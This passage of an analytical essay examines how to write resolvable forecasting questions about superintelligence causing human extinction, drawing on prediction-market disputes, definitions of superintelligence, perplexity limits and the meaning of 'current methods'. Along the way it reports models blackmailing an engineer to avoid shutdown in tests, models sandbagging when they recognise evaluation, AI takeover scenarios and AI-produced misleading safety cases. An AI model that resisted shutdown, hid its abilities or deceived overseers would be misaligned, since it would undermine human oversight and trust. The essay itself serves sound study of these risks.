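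Losing traders blamed the voters. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power. Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, counted seven holders with a combined 50.3% and concluded that they had effectively decided the outcome. But if 99% of the votes were for "yes", nearly all the smaller voters agreed with the big ones. Calcalist also reports that some voting wallets seem to have held positions in the market, which is a more serious complaint.

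The ruling is defensible on the question's literal wording, since the memorandum contained the word "permanent". It looks poor given the question's intent, because the two countries had yet to settle Iran's nuclear program and were attacking each other again by the time Calcalist wrote. One more clause could have settled the main point: "An agreement that declares a permanent end to hostilities counts even if it leaves a final settlement to later talks." The opposite rule would have worked as well, as long as traders knew which one applied. A second clause could have stated whether an agreement counts from its announcement or its signing.

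The other dispute, earlier that month, was about timing. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Traders who had bet on "yes" argued that the company sold some before the deadline but disclosed it in a regulatory filing only afterward. A UMA vote settled the market as "no". The versions with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved "yes". According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the losing side had read "sells any Bitcoin by May 31" and thought the date of the sale counted, not the date of its disclosure.

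The missing clause here might have read "A sale counts if it takes place by May 31 and the company discloses it by June 30." Metaculus has a similar general policy for its "when" questions. Forecasters predict the date on which an event satisfies the criteria, and administrators can resolve the question later, once the evidence is conclusive. A deadline for building a superintelligence would need a similar rule, since a company could finish one in secret and announce it months later.

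### Three remedies and their costs

Both of these clauses are easy to write in hindsight. According to *Systematizing Epistemics*, question writers can either work out the details early and write them into the rules, or state principles and a procedure for applying them later, when a hard case comes up.

**Tighter wording** settles ambiguities before forecasting begins. It treats everyone equally, and nobody needs to trust a judge. But the question takes longer to write and read, and more clauses give the rules more chances to diverge from the headline, as happened in the student debt market. Tetlock warned that precision can also make a question less relevant. For example, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts the risk of mass atrocities, once asked about surrenders in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, although its real concern was whether the conflict was becoming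 less deadly.

Question writers can tighten the wording after forecasting has begun, but doing so may change the question that people have already answered. Polymarket issues "Additional context" in rare, unforeseen cases. Metaculus prefers to clarify a question soon after it opens, and often annuls a flawed one if a late correction would be unfair.

**A judging panel** can decide the answer when a question is due to resolve. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that could give a subjective answer to questions that no other source can resolve. A panel can also judge whether something was possible, even if nobody did it. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI would be able to learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. The technology was very probably good enough by 2020, but a question about what people had actually built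 would resolve no if nobody had built the player. A group of AI researchers could judge whether anyone could have built it, which is the more interesting question.

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the platform. Each question's resolution criteria name a person or group to choose the resolution that best fits the question as written. Metaculus can replace a member who isn't available.

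A panel requires experts' time, possibly decades after the question is written, and forecasters have to predict its judgment as well as the event. It is also only as trustworthy as its members. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found UMA token holders ruling on markets in which they had bets. UMA's voters are anonymous and their influence comes from the tokens they hold, so this is better evidence about how to choose a panel than about panels in general. A panel could, for instance, bar its members from betting.

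**Leaving the decision to the question's creator** is the easiest way to handle unclear wording. On Manifold, whoever creates a market normally resolves it. Manifold's rules let moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong. If the creator's reading is "defensible, even if poorly", moderators can suggest a different answer but must leave the resolution alone. If an inactive creator leaves behind a market with unclear criteria, three moderators must all agree on an answer, or the market closes with no result.

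When creators resolve their own questions, people ask far more of them, but traders start predicting how the creator will rule. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* discusses a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. The creator planned to resolve it to a percentage if it was unclear who had carried out an attack. The essay argues that if serious money had been at stake, the most profitable research would have been into how sympathetic the creator had previously been to Russia or Ukraine. Traders can reduce this problem by asking the creator about hypothetical cases in advance, preferably where everyone can read the answers. In the same discussion, an engineer at Manifold conceded that subjective resolution suits bets among friends but is bad for questions with a larger audience. Metaculus bars authors from resolving their own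 questions.

These remedies can work together. A council can apply detailed written criteria and use judgment only where the criteria don't settle the question. A creator can publish the intent behind the question before anyone bets, so that traders can hold the creator to it.

### Automating the work

Writing and checking questions is slow. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch reported on a system that uses AI agents to do both. They gave it 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with revenue forecasts for large American companies. Some agents searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and others added precise criteria. The system produced 14,073 questions.

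Separate agents then graded each question. It had to receive the top grade for overall quality, lack of ambiguity and whether another agent could find the answer. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025.

In January, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5. To check the results, the researchers hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each. The expert found that the system had answered two questions wrongly, answered two others that it should have annulled, and correctly annulled one.

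The paper estimates from this sample that 3.9% of the generated questions need annulling, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. It puts the error rate of the automatic resolver at 4.9%. These figures are slightly higher than the raw counts of 3 and 4 in 100 because the researchers started from the assumption that any rate was equally likely. In practice, this adds one success and one failure to the sample:

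$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 3.9\%, \qquad \frac{4+1}{100+2} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The sample is small, and the 95% interval for annulments, 1.1% to 8.4%, only just includes the Metaculus figure. The comparison also favors the machines because their questions all resolved within about three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years and have more time to go wrong. The paper gives no matching error rate for human resolvers, so we can't tell from its 4.9% whether the agents are better or worse than Metaculus's administrators.

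The system was better at writing questions than at recognizing bad ones afterward. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions (0.3%), but the expert's sample suggests it should have annulled several dozen. The expert would have annulled three questions in the sample, all of which lacked data. A US government shutdown had interrupted one source, and the other two had never published the required figures.

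Negative answers also caused trouble. The news would certainly cover an American attack on Greenland, so a lack of coverage is good evidence that none took place. It is much weaker evidence about whether the US Treasury added five names to a sanctions list, a question the Gemini agents got wrong.

Bosse and colleagues suggest conditional questions as a next step, and their set already includes one. It asks whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open "if a federal government shutdown occurs" between October 15 and December 31, 2025. A shutdown had already begun on October 1, and it lasted until mid-November. Going by the headline alone, one reader could decide that this shutdown met the condition and score the question, while another could decide that the condition required a new shutdown and annul the question.

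## What would count as superintelligence having been built?

A question about the book's claim can fail in the same way as the national parks question, because people may disagree about whether its condition came true. Someone has to decide whether an AI system is a superintelligence, and the available definitions differ greatly in how much they help with that decision.

### What an observer could check

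The best-known definition comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. To apply this, an observer would need a list of the domains and a rule for how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. "Greatly" is even harder to apply because, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, test scores can usually show that one system is better than another, but not how many times better. If an AI scores 95% on an exam and the best human scores 90%, the AI did better, but nobody can tell from those scores whether it greatly exceeds human performance.

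The book's working definition of superintelligence is AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The definition doesn't require a large margin, so an observer can check it one task at a time by comparing the system with the best person at each. "Almost" is harder to check because the number of tasks a system fails depends on how finely the observer divides the work. A system that beats every programmer but can't run a small company for a year could be counted as failing at one task or at hundreds.

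The Forecasting Research Institute puts a number on the exceptions by requiring AI to be better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains. If someone lists 200 domains, the AI can fail in at most nine. A question with this threshold is much easier to resolve, but whoever writes it still has to list the domains and decide whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. The definition also counts every domain equally, so the nine failures might be trivial or might include the planning and persuasion that an AI would need to take over.

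The book's stronger description, "smarter than humanity collectively", is almost impossible to check directly, because nobody has measured the intelligence of eight billion people working together. An observer could look for indirect signs, such as AI making more discoveries in a year than all scientists made in the previous ten years. But scientists would be using AI by then, so nobody could cleanly separate its contributions from theirs.

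*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how much it changes society. Economic statistics make deployment and societal change easier to observe than capability. But the book's claim is about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence, so a system that never leaves the laboratory counts.

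### Power to defeat humanity

Arnold defines superintelligence as AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity, which covers the systems that matter most to the book's argument. Because this definition assumes the AI could win, the forecast only has to address whether the AI would want to defeat humanity and whether its victory would kill everyone.

Defining superintelligence as AI that could defeat humanity also makes the condition hard to check, because nobody can safely let an AI try. An AI that tried and failed would appear not to have been powerful enough, so the question's administrators would treat the condition as unmet and annul the question. If an AI had the power but never used it, people might never learn that it qualified. Observers could be sure the condition was met only after an AI had won. The claim then becomes "if an AI defeats humanity, everyone dies", which is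 nearly true by definition, though it could still be false if the AI kept some people alive.

None of this counts against Arnold, who was explaining an argument and not writing a forecasting question.

### Systems that barely qualify

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, is sympathetic to the book's claim as long as it includes "with current methods". But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (IABIED is the book), he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about arbitrarily intelligent systems when they should consider ones just capable enough to count as superintelligent. They argue that AIs will acquire goals badly at odds with human ones and then conspire against people. Shlegeris finds this much more convincing for an AI vastly smarter than humans than for one that barely qualifies. A system slightly better than the best human strategist might still leave traces that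 its overseers notice, or lose to a well-prepared government.

This matters for a forecast because, unless capabilities jump, the first system to cross any threshold will only just cross it.

Setting a higher threshold for superintelligence may lower the number of deaths to expect if an AI takes over. Shlegeris expects fewer deaths from a takeover by a vastly superhuman AI than from one by an AI barely able to win, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to get their resources even if it would prefer not to.

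Maya, the forecaster from the earlier example, can show how much the choice matters. She gave a 60% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2100 and a 9% chance that AI kills everyone. Suppose she had the book's working definition in mind, and also has views about stronger systems. Out of 100 possible futures, she expects the following:

| Threshold | Futures in which AI reaches it | Of these, everyone dies in | Chance that everyone dies if AI reaches it |
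|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds every human at almost every mental task | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Smarter than humanity collectively | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Able to defeat humanity | 20 | 9 | 45% |

Maya's expectations are the same in every row, but the stricter definitions leave out futures in which AI stays too weak to kill everyone. Her 18 takeovers would likewise be 30% of the futures counted in the first row and 90% of those in the last.

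A stricter threshold doesn't always raise the probability. Shlegeris sees substantial risk from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, partly because people might hand control to them. If three of Maya's nine extinctions came from AI that never outthought humanity as a whole, the middle row would fall to 6 in 30, or 20%.

### Metaculus's AGI questions

Question writers can avoid arguing about intelligence by listing concrete tests. Metaculus did this in 2020 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do four things:

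- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
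- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

A companion question about "general" AI uses a harder Turing test, programming problems, a multiple-choice exam, and a robotics task in which the system assembles a model car from instructions.

These tests are now outdated. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. Leading models have probably been trained on most published SAT exams, so a model could easily get the required score and still break the rule about training. The companion question requires an average of 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and there is little room left to improve.

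Even so, both questions were still open on October 26, 2026. Metaculus showed a median date of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast for the weak version began on September 23, 2026, more than a month earlier, so some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system already existed, or had not updated their answers. The weak question was more likely still open because no laboratory has much reason to train a leading model on an old Atari game under these exact conditions and announce the result than because weakly general AI was a year away.

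Critics also object that a system could pass all the tests without being dangerous. The rules exclude a bundle of separate specialized programs, but a company could train one neural network on all four tasks, and it might be poor at everything else. Defenders reply that the tests are so varied that any system able to pass them could do many other things, including AI research, and could then improve itself into a superintelligence. The critics have the better argument. None of the tests measures whether a system can design a better AI, so the defenders' claim that it could is an additional forecast.

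In another Metaculus question, the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add, and different people answered the two questions, but the model car requirement may also contribute to this ordering, because a system could outthink everyone on Earth without having the robotic hardware to build the car.

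Metaculus also gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The book's claim is similar, but its condition is superintelligence rather than AGI. Someone who accepts the claim could still answer 1% if they expected superintelligence to arrive much more than five years after AGI.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no list of tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

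$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss because it measures the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

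On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, used *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

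In 2022, Shlegeris and three colleagues found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. By perplexity, which measures this skill, AI became superhuman years ago, so a perplexity threshold for superintelligence can't simply be "better than people". Someone would have to pick a score and show what a model with that score can do. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have known this in advance. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where," he wrote of OpenAI's graph, in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

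Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but described three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks and receive feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's best example, which compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

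Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. He would also track how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of the first problem for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a system at the 0.7 threshold in 2030 would be more capable than one at the same threshold in 2027.

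Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, a gap about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could also create a shared set of test texts fairly easily.

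"A model scores below 0.7" would pass the clairvoyance test once the texts and units are fixed. It could be used to ask a useful question about what happens after models reach that level, but it would be a poor substitute for the condition in the book's claim, because a model that scores below 0.7 might not be superintelligent, and one that scores above it might become superintelligent through reinforcement learning. Perplexity would work better as one of several measurements that a judging panel considers.

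### Catastrophe before any official finding

Whatever the threshold, it takes time to discover that a system has crossed it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, almost seven weeks later. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders may not even know that a system exists. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November.

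Testing may also become less reliable as models approach the threshold. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them. A model that recognized a test could hide its abilities by deliberately performing badly.

The AI that the book describes would have strong reason to act before anyone announced what it was. Metaculus's AGI questions require a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a question about superintelligence copied those words, a system that killed everyone before the announcement would never meet the condition, and the rules would annul the question in the case that the book predicts.

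This would distort the probability as well. Suppose that in five of Maya's nine extinctions, AI kills everyone before any official finding. A question that counts only official findings would leave them out, and her answer would drop from 9 in 60 to 4 in 55, or about 7%. Treating any human extinction caused by AI as proof that a superintelligence existed would restore those five futures, but it could make the probability too high. If Maya also expected three futures in which a weaker AI killed everyone, perhaps by helping people make a pathogen, this rule would add them to both counts and give 12 in 63, or about 19%.

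The condition works better if it depends on whether someone has built the system, with an announcement treated only as evidence. The clairvoyant can then answer even if nobody on Earth found out in time. Evaluators could confirm that a system had crossed a lower threshold earlier and at less risk, but the first systems to cross it would be the ones for which Shlegeris finds the book's argument weakest.

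## What counts as "current methods"?

The methods clause limits the claim in two ways, to "anything remotely like current techniques" and to "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Techniques are what engineers do to a system, and understanding is what they know about why it works and how it will behave. Either can change without the other. A laboratory might adopt a new kind of training because it gets good results, without knowing why, or it might explain a method it has used for years.

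The clause requires both, so the claim doesn't cover a system if either one changes enough. But "remotely" makes the claim broad, since a method can differ greatly from today's methods and still remotely resemble them.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could refer to September 2025, when the book came out, or to the time when someone builds the system. In the second case, the clause would exclude almost nothing, because builders always work from the understanding of their own day, and the claim would be about as broad as the book's title.

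### Grown systems and human ratings

On Arnold's reading, methods count as current if engineers grow an AI more than they craft it. *IABIED Book Review* explains that engineers grow a language model by running gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it scores better on its training task. They don't write its abilities line by line, and they don't need to understand the result. Arnold notes in *The title is reasonable* that they also can't confidently predict how powerful the next system will be or how it will handle edge cases. This could still be true in 2045, so his reading doesn't depend on a date.

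A narrower reading equates current methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this reading in a review of the book, asking whether a superintelligence built "with roughly the methods we're currently using (RLHF)" would kill or disempower everyone. He gave a 70% chance that such training would prevent catastrophic misalignment.

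Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that he was less than 70% sure RLHF would play any meaningful part in making a superintelligence. Human ratings are expensive, and most of the computing power already went to other kinds of training. He thought that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, RLHF might look as outdated as writing an AI's goals by hand.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that "RLHF" in the review stood for ordinary alignment training. 1a3orn argued that no leading laboratory still used RLHF in its old form, so a critic had to address the best methods in use. Harms conceded that he had missed this, even though he had discussed the review with its author before replying. Another commenter thought the original wording was unclear, because some of the blogger's arguments don't work if the reader substitutes a different method for RLHF.

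The blogger's probability depends on how "current methods" is read. He multiplies five probabilities: a 90% chance that someone builds artificial superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods also fail, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity.

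$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%$$

This is his probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The book's claim assumes that someone builds the system, so the 90% drops out. If "current methods" means ordinary training alone, the builders don't have the more sophisticated methods, and the second 30% drops out too. That leaves 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%. If it means whatever methods exist when the system is built, the second 30% stays and the result is 2.9%. He admits that the line between ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods is "a bit blurry".

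### From the caveated claim to the title

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris complains that the book switches between two versions of its claim. He is sympathetic to the version with the caveat about methods but rejects the one without it. He points out that getting from the first to the second requires an extra premise, and he considers two candidates.

One view is that someone will build superintelligence in a world very similar to today's, either because it happens soon or because weaker AIs have hardly any effect before then. Shlegeris used to argue this way. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares do, since they decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

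The other is that the changes won't matter. On this view, everyone dies even if powerful AI has existed for years by the time someone builds a superintelligence, and researchers have much more experience with AIs that take harmful actions nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks the authors are confident of this but say almost nothing to support it. He disagrees because he expects many opportunities to reduce the risk in the years before superintelligence.

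Maya gives 45% to the claim with the caveat and 15% to the claim without it. Her 15% would rise to 45% if she either became certain that the builders would use today's methods or decided that newer methods would be no safer. She believes neither, so she can take the caveated sentence much more seriously than the title.

One commenter on Shlegeris's post compares his hopes to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years, with AI's help. The commenter now considers this only "moderately crazy", but thinks people who hear of such a plan should be very worried about it.

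Arnold argues that many critics of the book don't reject the caveated sentence. In his essay's alternative title, he says he doesn't believe they "actually disagree particularly with the core thesis". Someone who expects at least one company to be careful enough to stop before training a system it can't handle has a reason to doubt the book's call to halt development everywhere, but can still accept that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Others agree that safety requires better understanding but expect it to arrive without a halt. Arnold thinks they disagree with the book only in degree.

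Arnold is largely right about Shlegeris, who mainly objects to the uncaveated version. (Shlegeris also doubts that barely superhuman systems would behave as the book predicts, and that a takeover would kill everyone.) But Bentham's Bulldog rejects the caveated claim too, because even 9.6% is far below "very high probability". Arnold's reply also doesn't answer Shlegeris's complaint about switching, since the title has no caveat.

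Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, giving his personal view, summarizes Yudkowsky's message as "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." He compares this with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's version, which adds "under anything like current conditions" and "probably". Muehlhauser's own view since 2010 has been close to Mowshowitz's, except that he also counts futures in which people survive but are severely disempowered.

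"Conditions" covers more than "methods". If governments agreed to inspect every large training run, conditions would change a great deal even if engineers kept training models the same way. The caveat doesn't remove all the disagreement between Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser thinks they differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology in poorly understood circumstances. When he allows for other people's opinions and for comparisons with past cases, he hasn't consistently gone as far as "probably".

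### How far methods have moved

Work published in 2026 has already made the boundary harder to draw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that alignment training for Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in 2025, consisted mostly of standard RLHF on chat conversations. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since added three kinds of training material:

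- documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values that the company wants the model to have
- stories about AIs behaving admirably
- conversations in which Claude advises someone who faces an ethical dilemma

In experiments, training on a large set of constitution documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On a set of such tests, training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a collection 28 times larger, made up of examples that closely resembled the tests.

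Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between a model's initial training on text and its alignment training. In this stage, the model learns from documents about the specification it is supposed to follow. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that the constitution plays "a crucial role" in Anthropic's training.

A question that defines current methods as RLHF on chat conversations is already out of date. On Arnold's reading, much less has changed, because engineers still grow these models. The techniques have changed more than researchers' understanding of them. Kutasov and colleagues found several of their results surprising and don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than chat does. They also describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

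It is also unclear how much new understanding safety requires. *IABIED* (2025), a blog review, reports about 75% confidence that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and suggests that they mainly lack the evidence to tell which ideas are right. If researchers confirmed a 2024 idea in 2029, they could reasonably disagree about whether their understanding had changed. The reviewer also expects almost superhuman AIs to help build superintelligence, which would make the situation "modestly different" from unaided humans building it.

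AIs have begun to do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

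Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Whether this work falls under the methods clause depends on how new the agents' methods were. Anthropic says the agents mostly converged on approaches that the research literature already favored. The web version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that 98% of the proposals for sycophancy followed a technique from a 2023 paper. These techniques are current by any 2025 standard, even though an AI chose them.

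The agents also moved further from the literature when another model rejected proposals that weren't original enough. With this filter, the winning method for sycophancy scored 64 for novelty, compared with 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, the scores were 66 and 41. In a broader audit of behavior, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers allowed Sonnet 5 to create training data but not to propose new training methods, so the improvement didn't require a new one.

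### Five imagined systems

Future systems could differ from today's in more ways than these. Suppose someone builds each of the following superintelligences, using methods that are standard at the time:

- **Scaled-up chatbot:** a much larger language model that its makers align with human ratings and can't predict.
- **Constitution model:** a similar model that learns from documents, stories and an AI's feedback, with no human ratings. Its makers can't predict it either.
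- **AI-aligned model:** a model aligned by new methods that AI researchers discovered. Those AIs can predict its behavior, but no human can follow their reasoning.
- **Transparent model:** a model trained with human ratings, whose makers can read its goals and predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.
- **New learner:** a system grown by a learning procedure unrelated to gradient descent, which people understand even less well than today's training.

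| System | Grown and unpredictable | Trained with RLHF | Remotely like 2025 methods | Standard on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constitution model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-aligned model | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Transparent model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New learner | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |

The readings agree only about the scaled-up chatbot. The "standard on the day" reading counts every system as built with current methods. The RLHF reading gives two odd results. It excludes the constitution model because that model lacks human ratings, and it includes the transparent model, even though its makers understand it far better than anyone understands today's systems.

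The new learner's technique is so different that, if "current methods" is read literally, a system that used it and killed everyone might not count in the claim's favor. But someone who accepts the book's argument would presumably fear the new learner at least as much as the chatbot, because people understand it less well.

Whether the AI-aligned model falls under the claim depends on whose understanding counts, which the book's sentence doesn't settle. If an AI's understanding is enough, "the present understanding of AI" has changed, and the model falls outside the claim. If humans have to understand it, the model falls within the claim, because they know no more than they did in 2025, even though they have an AI that does. A forecaster who expects AIs to do most alignment research should ask which rule applies before giving a number, because the answer could decide whether most of the futures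 they imagine meet the condition.

### Could any outcome prove the claim wrong?

If someone builds a superintelligence and nobody dies, a defender of the book could say that the builders must have understood AI much better than people did in 2025. If defenders said this about every safe superintelligence, the claim would be unfalsifiable.

Suppose Ben gives a 90% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone. Out of 100 possible futures, he expects a superintelligence in 90 and extinction in nine of those. Assume that the builders use 2025 methods in all 90. If a judge looks only at the methods, Ben's probability for the book's claim is 9 in 90, or 10%. If the judge instead decides that the 81 futures with survivors don't count as "current methods" because people survived, the probability becomes 9 in 9, or 100%, and Ben would appear certain of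 a claim he thinks is probably wrong.

The defender's inference has some basis, because a safe superintelligence would be some evidence that its makers knew what they were doing, though they could also have been lucky. Success without full understanding has a small-scale precedent. Kutasov and colleagues' methods greatly reduced bad behavior on tests, and they still can't fully explain why. If a superintelligence turned out to be safe without its makers fully understanding why, it would count against the book's claim.

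Arnold's reading allows for such a result, because observers don't need to know whether anyone later died to check whether a developer predicted a system's power and behavior. The "current methods" clause makes the claim unfalsifiable only if people use the outcome to decide what the methods were. Question writers can prevent this by having judges classify the methods first, or by giving that decision to people who don't know the outcome.

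Judges could also make the opposite mistake and credit builders with understanding they lacked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", persuading researchers that a dangerous system is safe even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) If a panel accepted such a case as proof of better understanding, it would rule that the clause didn't cover the system. If the system then killed everyone, the question would be annulled even though this is the kind of disaster the book predicts.

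### Three ways to fix the clause

**A list of features** could count a system as built with current methods if it is a neural network that gets most of its abilities from automated training on large amounts of data. This would include the scaled-up chatbot and the constitution model without depending on a particular alignment technique. Developers' understanding of a system is harder to list, but the question could require them to publish predictions before training. If they correctly forecast what the system could do and how it would behave in difficult cases chosen by outsiders, the system would fall outside the clause. The outsiders would have to choose carefully, since a developer could pass an easy test without understanding much.

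A list could also limit the number of new ideas. In 2020, forecasting questions on the forum LessWrong asked whether artificial general intelligence would come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three more insights of similar importance, or from more than three. One reader asked what counted as an insight of that size. They thought a successor to backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network, would qualify, but were unsure about breakthroughs in the automated design of networks. People who agreed about every technical advance could still disagree about how many insights there had been.

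**A cut-off date** is simpler. The question could cover any superintelligence built before 2035, whatever the methods. A clairvoyant could easily apply this rule, but it would include a transparent model from 2034 and exclude a scaled-up chatbot from 2036. The question could instead allow only techniques published before the book, but that would exclude nearly everything. Even a familiar language model wouldn't count if its makers had added the training stage that Li and colleagues described in May 2026.

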